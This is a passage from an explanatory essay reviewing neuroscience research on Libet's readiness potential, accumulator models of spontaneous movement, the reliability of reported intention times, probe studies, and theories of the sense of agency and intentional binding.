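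The simulation also predicted that neurons which ramp together should already fire in a correlated way before the ramp begins. The team confirmed this in recordings of single neurons from the medial frontal cortex of human patients. This is better evidence than another good fit to the readiness potential, because nobody had built the simulation to match this correlation. But it doesn't rule out the older interpretation, because neurons in a circuit for deliberately preparing movements might also fire together beforehand. Medical Xpress (2024) quotes Maoz as saying that the work exposes researchers' bias towards seeing a causal mechanism where there "may really be just a correlation".

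Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani (2025), in *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states*, built a network that simulated six areas of the human brain and trained it to form circuits linking perception and action. They counted each time noise ignited one of these circuits as a decision to act. The network reproduced the waiting times and the readiness potential. It also showed smaller surges that died away, like the one in the sixth run of the example above.

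### A steady ramp would look much the same

*Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) shows that a model without any noise during the wait can fit much of the same data. Each run starts with a random level between 0 and 4,000 and a random slope, then climbs in a straight line to a threshold of 6,000. A run that starts at 2,000 and climbs by one unit per millisecond takes four seconds, and anyone who knew its starting level and slope could calculate that time as soon as the run began.

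These straight lines produce a realistic spread of waiting times, and their average closely resembles the readiness potential. They also account for the interruption experiment, since the higher a line has climbed when the click sounds, the less distance it has left to cover. Because the lines only climb, fast responses should be more common late in a trial, which is not what Schurger and colleagues found. This is a difficulty for both models, since the accumulator's level also climbs for the first few seconds.

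Some animal recordings favour the steady ramp. In zebrafish, *Ramp-to-threshold dynamics in a hindbrain population controls the timing of spontaneous saccades* (2021) reports neurons whose activity climbs to a fixed level before spontaneous eye movements, at a rate that varies between movements. Researchers could predict when the eyes would move by extending the ramp. In another study, which Schurger has cited in support of the accumulator, rats waited for a large reward but sometimes gave up and took a small one. However, Bogler and colleagues note that most of the activity that predicted how long a rat would wait occurred around or before the start of the trial. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (2022) reports that neural activity predicted lever pulls several seconds ahead and that the timing of these predictions changed in some mice as they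 practised, which suggests that learning and planning contribute alongside noise. These studies show that brains can use steady ramps, though eye movements in fish and lever pulls by thirsty mice may work differently from a student's wrist movement.

You also can't tell from a good fit which part of a model the readiness potential corresponds to. In the 2012 model, it is the level of activity that comes out of the accumulator. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, instead fitted it with the average noise that goes into the accumulator, using noise that drifts slowly, as real brain activity does. Both versions fit well. Nobody has directly measured the fluctuations that are supposed to generate the readiness potential.

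Bogler and colleagues also think that discussions of the accumulator have exaggerated the role of noise. By the time a run of the 2012 model crosses the threshold, the steady push has contributed 0.7 on average and the noise has contributed zero on average, because its positive and negative contributions cancel out across runs. In 52.7% of runs, activity crosses within 5 seconds, while the push is still raising it, rather than settling near the threshold before a chance fluctuation carries it over. In the 2018 version, the push alone would raise activity toward 0.167 (0.1/0.6), which is above the threshold, so activity would cross it in about 2.3 seconds even without noise.

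This correction is fair, but it addresses a different question from the one Libet raised. The push explains why people move at all within a reasonable time. It is the same in every run, so in the accumulator only the noise can explain why someone moves after six seconds in one trial and twelve in the next.

### Free and forced choices

*Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (2025) describes brain recordings from 49 adults who either chose freely between two options or had to select the only one available. They always responded with the right hand, which helped to separate choosing an option from preparing a particular movement. Two signals rose more steeply before fast responses and reached about the same level just before the key press, as an accumulator would. One was a positive voltage towards the back of the head, which the researchers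 link to the forming decision, and the other was a change in brain rhythms linked to preparing the hand.

The readiness potential also reached a common level, but its slope varied less reliably with the speed of the response. The researchers think it is more like a late gate that releases the movement than a decision taking shape. If so, both the early-decision view and the 2012 model tie it too closely to deciding. None of the signals differed reliably between free and forced choices, although a small difference could have escaped detection. People presumably feel that more options are open when they have two than when they have one, so these signals are poor candidates for what produces that feeling.

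### What each reading means for the feeling

Half a second before she bends her wrist, one of Libet's students may feel that she could move now or keep waiting. If the early-decision view is right, her brain has already decided to move. Her feeling is then misleading even by a compatibilist's standards, because the decision has been made whether or not determinism is true. The feeling is still partly right, since she can stop herself until about 200 ms before the movement. On the steady-ramp model, her feeling would be misleading throughout the wait, because the ramp's start and slope determine when she moves unless something intervenes.

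On the late-decision view, nothing is settled at that point. The same rise in activity could still die away, so she is right, in the everyday sense, that she could go on waiting. Whether she is right in the stronger sense that Searle and Campbell describe depends on whether the fluctuations are undetermined, which the model does not specify. As Bogler and colleagues point out, noise may be random only in the sense that we can't predict it. Schurger's simulations use pseudo-random numbers, which a computer generates by a fixed rule.

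The late-decision view gives less support to the student's feeling that the choice is up to her. Schurger and colleagues give the example of someone reading a newspaper with a cup of coffee within reach. They put it there to drink and will take a sip sooner or later, but their reasons don't explain why they reach for it now and not half a second later. Similarly, the student intended to move, and she is right to feel that she moved because of that intention, but if she also feels that she picked the exact moment, she is probably wrong.

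A defender of Libet can also reply that a drift towards a threshold is still unconscious brain activity. Schurger and colleagues suggest that the brain decides at about the time people report wanting to move, roughly 150 ms before the movement. That would remove the delay between the decision and the wish, but it wouldn't show that the wish causes anything. The threshold crossing might produce both the wish and the movement. So Ota could be right that our actions only seem to begin in consciousness, even if Libet was wrong that the brain decides well before people report wanting to move.

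Schurger and colleagues suggest that when people have reasons for a choice, those reasons can drive the same kind of mechanism that is otherwise driven mainly by noise. A strong preference would then lead a person to one option almost regardless of the noise, while noise could tip a choice between two nearly equal options. This fits the older psychological evidence that people feel more in control when they know what they want. It fits less well with the view of some libertarians that free will is found in close calls, because noise would have the most influence on those choices.

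## Can people say when they formed an intention?

Libet dated the wish to move from what his students remembered. Supporters of the late-decision view rely on such memories too when they point out that the brain seems to decide at about the time people report wanting to move. Both arguments depend on the reports being accurate to within a fraction of a second. But the students gave them only after they had moved, so they may have inferred from the movement when they had decided, rather than remembered a moment they had noticed.

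### Timing an inner event with a clock

In 1796, David Kinnebrook lost his job as an assistant at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich because his timings of stars crossing a line in the telescope did not match those of his superior. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel later showed that even well-trained observers differ consistently in this task. Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, based a clock with a moving pointer on the astronomers' method, and Libet later adapted it. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026) review what researchers have since learned about the clock's errors in *Decoding time from space*.

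Researchers know exactly when a sound occurred, so they can measure the error in people's reports of its timing. In an experiment by Miller and colleagues, one person's reports of the same kind of sound typically varied by about 111 ms from trial to trial. Averaging 40 trials, as Libet did, would reduce that random error to about 18 ms (111/√40). But averaging can't remove a constant bias, and the average error for a sound has ranged from 166 ms too early in one study to 95 ms too late in another. Biases of that size matter because the gap Libet measured was only a few hundred milliseconds.

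Nobody can measure the error in the time people report for an intention, because there is no independent record of when the intention occurred. But some reports are clearly wrong. Miller and colleagues asked people when they had decided to press a key, and 10–15% of the times they gave were later than the keypress.

Libet corrected his W times by the error his students made when reporting the time of a weak pulse on the hand. Han and colleagues point out that this correction works only if people take as long to become aware of an intention as they do of a pulse on the skin. That is doubtful, since errors differ even between the senses. In one experiment, people gave later times for touches than for sounds or flashes.

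The design of the clock also affects when people report forming an intention. They report a time closer to the keypress when the pointer moves faster or the clock face has fewer markings, but the length of the pointer and the size of the clock make no difference. Changing the speed or markings presumably doesn't change when the intention forms, so at least part of the W time comes from how people read the clock.

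Clock reports also rely on the assumption that an intention begins at a single moment. The philosopher John Searle described a man who, while thinking about a philosophical problem, suddenly gets up and walks across the room. He walks voluntarily and knows that he is walking, but he formed no intention beforehand. If a researcher asked him when he first intended to walk, he could easily pick a moment, and his answer would look as precise as anyone else's.

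### How later events change the report

Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2007), in *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution*, tested whether brain activity after a movement affects when people report having intended it. People made a simple spontaneous movement, and the researchers then disturbed activity in the pre-supplementary motor area with a magnetic pulse. The pulse led people to report an earlier time for their intention, and a later time for their movement, than they otherwise did. The effect was about as large when the pulse came 200 ms after the movement as when it came immediately. Control experiments suggested that the effect depended on where and when the researchers applied the pulse.

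A pulse after the movement can't change when the intention occurred. The researchers concluded that the perceived time of an intention depends at least partly on what the brain does after the movement. They suggested that the brain estimates this time by combining several noisy signals, and that a late pulse could still disturb the estimate. The pulse might have altered people's memory of an intention they did experience before moving, so the result doesn't show that they had no such experience.

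Trying to time an intention may affect when people say it occurred. In *On Measuring the Perceived Onsets of Spontaneous Actions* (2006), the same team reported that activity in the pre-supplementary motor area increases when people time their intentions. When people timed their movements instead, activity increased in a neighbouring area, and people with larger increases gave earlier times. The team's reanalysis of older data suggested that larger increases also go with earlier times for intentions.

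In *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, Banks and Isham (2009) played a beep 5 to 60 ms after people acted, to make them think they had acted later than they had. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided. At every delay except 5 ms, the average reported decision came after the muscles had started to move. In a second experiment, people watched their own hand on video. When the researchers delayed the picture by 120 ms, people reported deciding 44 ms later than they did without the delay.

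The researchers concluded that people largely infer when they decided from when they seem to have acted. The experiment shows that people use the apparent time of the movement, but not how much they use other information. The shift of 44 ms is only about a third of the 120 ms video delay, but this doesn't necessarily mean that other information had more influence. People could still feel their hand moving at the right time, so the movement may have seemed much less than 120 ms late.

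If people infer their W times, Libet's comparison with the readiness potential is much weaker evidence. He would have compared the start of a brain signal with an estimate that people made after the movement, and that estimate might be far from when they first wanted to move. But this does not support the ordinary view of the will either, because people feel as if they can simply observe when they decide, and someone who has to infer the time from a beep evidently can't observe it.

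Clock reports are not always reconstructions of this kind. Kang, Petzschner and colleagues asked people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and then to set a clock to the moment they had decided. An accumulator model fitted to these times predicted how accurate people's judgements would be. In one of the experiments, people had to wait for a tone before answering, so they couldn't have inferred the time of the decision from the time of the response. People's reports apparently do carry some information about when they reached a decision, at least when they have evidence to weigh.

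Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, found no effect of chilling a hand on when people reported intending to move or when they moved. The researchers suspected that sensations from the hand contribute to the activity that builds up to a decision, so a numb hand should delay both the intention and the movement. They had 78 people hold a hand and forearm in water at 10 °C for 20 seconds before performing Libet's task. People reported their intention an average of 76 ms before the keypress when they had chilled the hand that pressed the key, 67 ms when they had chilled the other hand, and 77 ms when they had only warmed the pressing hand. They waited about 4.5 seconds before pressing in all three conditions, and the statistical evidence strongly favoured no difference.

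This doesn't contradict Banks and Isham. Cold water dulls feeling in the hand, but it doesn't make the keypress seem to happen later, and people with a numb finger could presumably still tell when they had pressed. The chilling may also have been too mild, or pain may have sped people up enough to hide the effect of numbness. All three averages are less than half of Libet's 204 ms, another reason not to treat his figure as a constant.

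### An intention without a movement

If people use the time of a movement to judge when they intended it, their judgment should change when there is no movement. Researchers can't usually test this, because someone who intends to move a hand and doesn't change their mind will move it. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, tested it with a 27-year-old man who had lost the use of his hands after a neck injury. Surgeons had implanted 96 electrodes in the hand area of his primary motor cortex, the last part of the cortex on the route to the muscles. A computer used the recordings to detect when he was trying to close his hand, then stimulated his forearm muscles so that the hand closed around a ball. A tone followed 300 ms later. He then used a clock like Libet's to report when he had intended to move, when he had moved or when he had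 heard the tone.

When the researchers switched off the muscle stimulation, the man intended to close his hand but it stayed open. He reported the intention as coming 796 ms before the hand would have closed, compared with 597 ms when it did close. The movement therefore seems to make the reported time of the intention later and closer to the movement, much as actions and their effects seem closer together in temporal binding. But he could still report an intention when there was no movement to infer it from. The tone still sounded in these trials, so he may have inferred the intention from that instead.

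The team also compared his reports with the firing of neurons. On average, firing in the motor cortex began to rise within roughly 120 ms of the time he reported the intention. The neurons that Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman recorded further forward in the brain had changed their firing about a second earlier. But the motor cortex also contained some information about the coming movement before the man reported intending it. When the computer combined the signals from all the electrodes, its output began to differ between intended and unintended movements 1,100 ms before the hand closed, about half a second before the reported intention. This is evidence against the idea that the feeling of intending arises when activity reaches the motor cortex.

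Noel and colleagues stress that they studied one man, who had been using such a device for more than five years. He judged that his movements and the tones happened about half a second earlier than they did. He was fairly accurate about the interval between movement and tone, so comparisons between his reports are more reliable than any single time he gave.

### Choices that seem to come first

People can also be wrong about whether they had already chosen. In *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, Bear and Bloom (2016) asked people to choose quickly from a set of options before something drew attention to a randomly selected one. If people had really chosen beforehand from five options, for example, their choice should have matched the one that stood out about a fifth of the time.

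Matches were more common than chance when the option stood out soon after people thought they had chosen. The random event therefore influenced either the choice or the memory of it. People may still have been choosing when the option stood out, and the brain then dated the choice too early. Or they may have chosen something else and misremembered it. The first possibility gives us more reason to distrust the feeling of choosing, because people would have felt that they had already chosen while an outside event was still influencing their choice.

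Bear and Bloom suggest that people may systematically overestimate the role of consciousness in their choices. Their experiments involved hurried choices with nothing at stake, and the effect appeared only when the event followed closely. Someone who has spent a week deciding whether to accept a job probably knows whether she decided before the phone rang. But the experiments do suggest that a choice can seem complete before it is.

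### Asking before the movement

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking about an intention before the person acts on it. In 2008, Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett introduced a way to do this, now called the probe method. Their participants moved whenever they liked while tones sounded at unpredictable times. If people were already preparing to move when they heard a tone, they had to cancel the movement. Otherwise they ignored the tone.

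Suppose a woman can always tell 1.4 seconds beforehand that she is about to move. If she hears a tone two seconds before a movement, she isn't aware of any intention yet, so she ignores the tone and moves. If she hears it one second before, she cancels the movement. The recordings will then include many movements that came two seconds after a tone, but hardly any that came one second after. Matsuhashi and Hallett looked for the point at which tones became scarce, and estimated that people could tell they were going to move about 1,420 ms in advance.

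That is far earlier than Libet's W time, and even earlier than the average start of the readiness potential in his series with planned movements. Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2016), in *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, had the same people perform both tasks, and the probe method still gave significantly earlier times. This suggests that the gap is not just due to differences between the people in the two experiments.

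Matsuhashi and Hallett explained the difference by proposing two thresholds. As the brain prepares a movement, activity first crosses a latent threshold. From then on, people can report an intention if something directs their attention to it, but otherwise they may not notice it. Activity later crosses a higher, spontaneous threshold, and people become aware of the intention without being asked. On this account, the probe method measures the first crossing and Libet's clock measures the second. Verbaarschot and colleagues similarly think that both tasks measure one intention at different stages.

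The model is plausible because people often know things about themselves that they notice only when somebody asks, such as whether their shoes are tight. But Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, point out that the 2008 estimate relies on two assumptions. One is that people can judge instantly whether they are preparing to move. If the judgement takes 300 ms, an intention that forms 200 ms after the tone can still lead them to cancel, and the estimate will be 300 ms too early. The other is that making the judgement doesn't disturb the preparation, which is hard to believe when the person has to stop and think.

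Asking might also create the awareness it is supposed to detect. If you open a refrigerator to see whether the light is on, you will always find it on. Similarly, someone who hears a tone and checks whether she is about to move may become aware of an intention only because she checked. This is compatible with the two-threshold model, in which she could report the intention if asked but may have felt nothing before the tone.

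### Two probe studies that disagree

According to Gavenas and colleagues, earlier probe experiments seemed to link the readiness potential to awareness. In 2019, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues found a similar signal before tones when people said they had been preparing to move, but not when they said they hadn't. But participants reported preparation by moving immediately. Some may have been so close to moving that they couldn't have stopped, and those trials alone could have produced the signal.

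Gavenas and colleagues therefore told people to stop whenever they heard the tone, and to answer afterwards with the other hand. The researchers treated any press of the space bar within 200 ms of the tone as a movement the person could no longer stop. In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) instead gave people a meaningful task. Skilled typists had a minute to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Tones sometimes sounded between words, and typists who said they had been about to type then had to name the word.

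| | Gavenas and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Press a key at any time after about 3 seconds | Type words from a category |
| People in the brain analysis | 20 | 26 |
| Question | "Were you preparing to move when the tone occurred?" | "Were you about to type your next word?" |
| Average number of "yes" answers per person | 20 | 45 |
| Movements too late to stop | Analysed separately, 24% of interrupted trials | Excluded if the person typed something other than an answer, 2.4% of responses |
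| Zero point for the voltage | 2.5 to 2 seconds before the tone | Last 10 ms before the tone |
| Period compared | Last 250 ms before the tone | Last second before the tone |
| Stronger signal before "yes"? | No | Yes |

In the key-pressing study, the voltage before "yes" and "no" answers was so similar that the data were about eleven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. Movements that people could no longer stop followed a clear readiness potential, and when the researchers counted those trials as "yes" answers, the apparent link with awareness returned. This is good evidence that late movements can create a misleading result. It would be stronger if the signal before those movements had clearly exceeded the signal before "yes" answers in its average level, and not only in how steeply the voltage changed.

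The typing study estimated when people could first report an intention. Because the tone interrupted the next word, the researchers used the person's usual pauses to predict when that word would have begun. They then found the point at which people became as likely to answer "yes" as "no", which was 1,081 ms before the predicted start of typing in the first experiment and 1,295 ms in the second. These figures are uncertain, and both moved to about 1,800 ms when the researchers adjusted for a likely bias in their method. Still, all the estimates are much closer to Matsuhashi and Hallett's figure than to Libet's.

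In the second experiment, the researchers also recorded brain activity and found that a signal resembling the readiness potential was stronger before "yes" answers. They used a one-sided test, which makes it easier to find a difference in the predicted direction, but this result would also have been significant on an ordinary two-sided test. They also found weaker evidence that the brain had begun preparing the hand that would type the first letter, but this result would have just missed significance on a two-sided test.

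The different zero points alone probably don't explain the disagreement. If we set the voltage to zero immediately before the tone, the average over the preceding second mostly shows how much the voltage changed during that second. But Gavenas and colleagues also compared the slope of the voltage over the last second, which doesn't depend on the zero point, and found no difference.

Late movements are a more plausible explanation for the signal. Huang and colleagues excluded responses in which people typed part of a word instead of an answer, but typists who had nearly started a word may sometimes have managed to switch to typing "yes". Those trials would have stayed in the analysis and could have strengthened the signal. The researchers think most of the remaining tones came at least 600 ms before typing would have started, but they had to estimate when it would have started.

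"Yes" also meant something different in the typing task, where people who gave that answer had usually found a word, while those who answered "no" were still searching for one. The signal might therefore reflect finding a word rather than preparing to type it, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the two. In support of this explanation, the signal was centred further forward on the head than the usual readiness potential. It was also larger than the signal before uninterrupted typing, although it should have been smaller if the tones had only interrupted ordinary preparation at different points. The researchers suggest it was larger because tones were more likely to fall in long pauses, which may come before larger readiness potentials. An experiment in which people found a word and then waited before typing it could help separate word-finding from preparation.

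In the key-pressing task, by contrast, people knew from the start which key they would press and that they would do so within a few seconds. They must have found it hard to say whether they were already preparing, and different people may have understood the question differently. These conditions could make a real link between the signal and awareness harder to detect. Both results could also be right, if people become aware of a specific plan in a way that they don't with a vague readiness to press a key.

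### What people are aware of before they act

Gavenas and colleagues simulated several models to explain how people answered the question. They found that an accumulator model could reproduce their results if people answered according to whether activity rose or fell in the 200 ms after the tone. People asked about the moment of the tone would then be basing their answers on what happened just after it, as in the experiments on clock reports.

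The researchers think people probably rely on a different signal. Certain brain rhythms over the motor cortex, which weaken as people prepare to move, were weaker before "yes" answers than before "no" answers. This difference was significant in one statistical test, but another was inconclusive. Even if the difference is real, it might show only that the brain was preparing the movement and that people could find this out when asked.

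Huang and colleagues argue that their results are hard to reconcile with the view that people make up their intentions afterwards. The typists reported an intention before they had typed anything, so they couldn't have inferred it from the action. They also became more likely to report one as the expected time of the next word approached. In the key-pressing task, people answered "yes" more often when the tone came later in the trial. That is weaker evidence, since they could have reasoned that after so long they must have been about to press. A typist who can name the word can base the report on more than elapsed time, though a quick typist might think of a word after hearing the tone.

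People can probably know what they are about to do before they do it, even though they are poor at saying afterwards when they first knew. It is less clear that they normally feel an intention during that time. Gavenas and colleagues point out that we can reach for a doorknob without being conscious of the intention to do so, but could report the intention if asked. If most intentions are like that, Libet's students may have had no distinct moment of wanting to move until he told them to watch for one.

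## How does the brain register an action as its own?

A person can reach for a doorknob without noticing any intention to do so and still be sure that they opened the door. The sense of agency therefore doesn't seem to depend on noticing an intention to act. Psychologists have mostly explained it with a theory borrowed from research on how the brain controls movement.

### The comparator model

According to the comparator model, the brain registers an action as its own when the feedback from the action matches the feedback it predicted. Suppose the woman with the ringing phone presses the red button to decline the call:

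1. She has a goal, which is to touch the red button.
2. Her brain works out a motor command, the pattern of muscle activity that should achieve the goal.
3. It sends the command to her muscles and a copy of the command to a "forward model", which predicts what she will see and feel if the muscles obey.
4. Her thumb moves, and signals from her skin, muscles and eyes arrive a moment later.
5. Her brain compares these signals with the prediction. If they match, she feels that she pressed the button. The worse the match, the weaker the feeling.

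The brain also needs such predictions to control movement. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* explains that a motor system that waited for feedback before correcting its errors would be slow and leave the animal vulnerable.

The model explains why people feel less in control when researchers delay or distort the feedback from their movements. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* describes another finding in its favour, that a touch feels weaker when we produce it ourselves, as when we try to tickle ourselves. The brain can weaken a sensation it has already predicted. The model also fits an observation in *From action intentions to action effects*, that we rarely have a vivid experience of agency but notice at once when an action goes wrong. A system that looks for mismatches would have little to detect while everything went to plan.

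Knoblich and Repp (2009) describe an earlier experiment of theirs that separated the evidence from movement from other evidence of control. Expert musicians tapped a steady beat while hearing tones. At an unpredictable moment, control of the tones switched from their taps to a computer or the other way round, and they had to say when they noticed. Later they sat still, listened to recordings of the tones and again tried to detect the switch. They did better while tapping, so comparing their taps with the tones must have helped. But the recordings also contained a clue, because human timing is slightly irregular and the computer's was perfect. The musicians also reported a switch that hadn't happened more often when the computer was in control than when they were, perhaps because people tend to assume that they are in control.

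### Where the model falls short

If you shake a snow globe, you feel that you caused the flurry, even though you couldn't have predicted the path of a single flake. Defenders of the comparator model can say that you predicted a flurry and got one. But they then need to specify how detailed a prediction has to be, and detail seems to matter less than one might expect.

Penton, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits*, had people steer a cursor along a winding path and rate how much control they had. Ratings fell when the cursor strayed further from where the hand had sent it, and when it sometimes froze while the hand moved or moved while the hand was still. In another version, the cursor jumped at random among 5, 10, 30 or 60 possible positions around its proper place. More possible positions made the cursor harder to predict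 but did not reliably lower ratings. After the researchers adjusted for the size of the errors and for how well people thought they had done, one group reported more control when the cursor was less predictable.

The brain can also detect a mismatch without the person feeling any loss of control. According to Knoblich and Repp, people whose movements are distorted on a screen start correcting for the distortion long before they notice it. When a computer secretly corrected typists' errors or inserted new ones, the typists took responsibility for what appeared on the screen.

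*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the typists were comparing the result with their goal, and that the prediction plays no part. Usually nobody can tell these explanations apart, because people choose movements they expect to achieve their goals. The researchers separated them by giving false feedback. In each of two experiments, 16 people moved a pen across a tablet towards a target on a screen, with the arm covered and the cursor invisible. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, except that some near misses turned it green and some hits turned it red. People then rated how responsible they felt for the colour.

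Suppose someone's hand goes slightly wide but the target turns green, signaling a hit. If the brain had predicted a miss from the motor command, green should be surprising, and the person should feel little agency. If the brain only compares the result with the goal, the person should feel a lot of agency. Ratings fit the second prediction, with people feeling more responsible for green than for red, and the accuracy of their movements made little or no difference.

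This is a serious problem for the comparator model if people's brains could tell that they had missed. But people missed in 69% of trials in one experiment and 76% in the other, so their brains' predictions may have been too vague to detect a miss. Schreiner and colleagues reply that a forward model this vague would be no use for judging control. In the second experiment, they also found that ratings still followed the goal when people missed a 60-pixel-wide target by as much as 120 pixels. For the wider of these misses, the comparator model did explain a small part of the ratings, as it should if the predictions were noisy, but a separate test found no effect of distance. The researchers acknowledge that people may simply have taken credit for success. Hitting the target was both the goal and a good result, so the experiments can't separate the effect of matching the goal from a tendency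 to take credit for good results.

### Weighing several kinds of evidence

Theories of cue integration still include the comparator, but its output is one piece of evidence among several. Other evidence might include who else is present, what the person was thinking just before acting, and whether the result was what they wanted. Schreiner and colleagues mention studies in which people felt more agency after researchers flashed the word "I" or "me" too briefly to be noticed. In Daniel Wegner's rival theory, the feeling of agency comes mainly from what the person was thinking just before acting.

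On the cue-integration account, the brain gives more weight to evidence that is more reliable. If two cues suggest the values x₁ and x₂, the best combined estimate is

estimate = (r₁x₁ + r₂x₂) / (r₁ + r₂)

where r is a cue's reliability, defined as 1/σ², and σ is the typical size of the cue's random error.

Suppose two friends are playing a video game, and one of them wonders how much of a character's movement she controls. The match between her hand and the character suggests 80%, with a typical error of 10 points. Her friend is also pressing buttons, which suggests 40%, with a typical error of 20. The reliabilities are 1/100 = 0.01 and 1/400 = 0.0025, so the match counts four times as much:

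(0.01 × 80 + 0.0025 × 40) / 0.0125 = 72%

Now suppose the connection becomes erratic, and the typical error of the first cue rises to 40. Its reliability drops to 1/1,600 = 0.000625, and the estimate becomes

(0.000625 × 80 + 0.0025 × 40) / 0.003125 = 48%

Both cues suggest the same things as before, but she feels less in control because she now relies mostly on the sight of her friend. Combining the cues also makes her estimate more precise. In the first case, its typical error is about 9 points, smaller than the error of either cue alone. These numbers are invented.

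The theory explains why one experiment finds that movement matters most and another finds that thoughts or results do, but it can also explain too much. Schreiner and colleagues complain that whenever the comparator seems to make no difference, a defender can say that the brain had reduced its weight to zero. The formula makes that claim testable, because a researcher who measured the error of each cue separately could calculate the weights in advance and check them against people's ratings. But the formula assumes that the cues concern the same thing. Before the brain averages evidence about a movement and a later event, it has to determine whether the two belong together.

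### Levels of intention and ease of choosing

A person can succeed at one level of an action and fail at another. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie distinguishes three levels of intention, which Knoblich and Repp use to organize the evidence. A distal intention concerns the future, such as the woman's plan to spend her day off with her children. A proximal intention concerns what to do now, such as declining this call. A motor intention specifies the movement, such as the path and force of her thumb. If her thumb slips but still lands on the red button, the movement has gone wrong but she has declined the call. If her colleague then rings the doorbell, her plan for the day is at risk even though she declined the call.

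Knoblich and Repp think the proximal level is probably central to the sense of agency, because it specifies what a person should perceive as a result of acting. That would explain why the people with the hidden cursor cared about the colour of the target and not the exact path of the pen. Pacherie's framework can also accommodate illusions of control, which would occur when expectations at the distal level override good evidence from the levels below. But it does not specify how much weight each level has, so it is better at organizing the findings than predicting them.

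In all these accounts, the sense of agency depends on a comparison with the action's result. Valérian Chambon and Patrick Haggard reported in 2012 that it also depends on how easily people select an action before they perform it. People pressed a left or right key to match the direction of an arrow, and a coloured patch then appeared. Just before that arrow, the researchers flashed another one too briefly for people to see consciously. People felt more control over the colours when the hidden arrow had pointed to the key they then pressed.

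Chambon and Haggard changed the timing so that a matching hidden arrow slowed people down, but people still felt more control after a matching arrow. The feeling therefore seems to come from how smoothly the brain settles on an action, rather than from people noticing that they responded quickly, and they can have it before there is any feedback to compare.

### Temporal binding

Most of these studies asked people how much control they felt, and the answers may reflect their beliefs about themselves as much as their experience. Many researchers have therefore used temporal binding as a measure that doesn't require people to think about agency.

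Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, used a clock like Libet's. Nine people pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed 250 ms later. In some blocks of trials they reported when they had pressed the key, and in others when they had heard the tone. In further blocks, a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex made their hand twitch before the tone, or a pulse elsewhere on the head made a click but moved nothing. The researchers compared each report with reports of the same event when it occurred alone.

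| What came before the tone | Shift in the time of that event | Shift in the time of the tone | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own keypress | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| A twitch caused by the pulse | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| A click without movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

The keypress and the tone seemed closer together when people acted voluntarily, but the twitch and the tone seemed further apart when the pulse moved their hand. Haggard and colleagues concluded that a specific brain process, which they called intentional binding, binds intentional actions to their effects. In a second experiment with 12 people, the tone seemed to come 97 ms early when it always followed the keypress by 250 ms, but only 11 ms early when it always followed by 650 ms. When the delay varied unpredictably, the tone seemed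 only 32 ms early after 250 ms, and slightly late after the longer delays.

A voluntary keypress differs from a twitch caused by magnetic stimulation in predictability as well as intention, because people know when they are about to press a key but not when the twitch will come. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, cite a study that made involuntary movements as predictable as voluntary ones and found no difference in binding between the two.

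Binding also doesn't seem to depend on the detailed predictions of a forward model. In *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012) found that binding was no stronger when people could predict which effect their action would have.

### Causes without intentions

Binding might reflect a belief about causes. Causes and their effects usually occur close together in time, so a brain that is unsure exactly when two events happened could reasonably move its estimates closer together if one event seems to have caused the other. On this view, intention has no special role, and a machine that causes an effect should produce just as much binding as a person's intentional action.

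In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012), Marc Buehner tested this with a machine that pressed a button. People predicted when a light would flash after a fixed delay of between half a second and 1.3 seconds. Depending on the condition, the delay began when they pressed a button, when the machine pressed it, or when another light flashed. On average, their predictions were 27 ms early after their own press, 36 ms early after the machine's and 6 ms late after the other light. In a second experiment, predictions were again earlier after both kinds of press than after the other light. The machine had no intentions, and nobody reported imagining that it did. But this is indirect evidence about binding, because people predicted when the flash would occur instead of judging when it had occurred.

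In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Keisuke Suzuki, Warrick Roseboom and colleagues had people in virtual reality press a button, watch a recording of their own virtual hand pressing it, or see the button go down by itself. People then estimated the time until a tone. Pressing the button and watching the hand shortened the estimates equally, although people reported more agency when they pressed it themselves. In a NeuroBanter blog post, *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), one of the researchers suggests that this shortening, known as intentional binding, may occur whenever the brain infers that events have a common cause, regardless of intention.

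Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, tried to repeat this result in three experiments, each with 26 people, and failed every time. The real delay averaged 467 ms, and people's average estimates were:

| Experiment | Pressed the button | Watched a hand press it | Saw it move by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms |
| 2 | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms |
| 3 | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms |

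Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that intention rather than causation produces binding. They had expected to explain their disagreement with the earlier study by people's tendency to give estimates near the middle of the range, but their data did not support this, and they now suspect that study's hand-tracking equipment. Their results are good evidence that pressing a button produces more binding than watching one go down. But a person who presses a button also moves, and movement can distort the perception of time, so the extra binding need not come from the intention.

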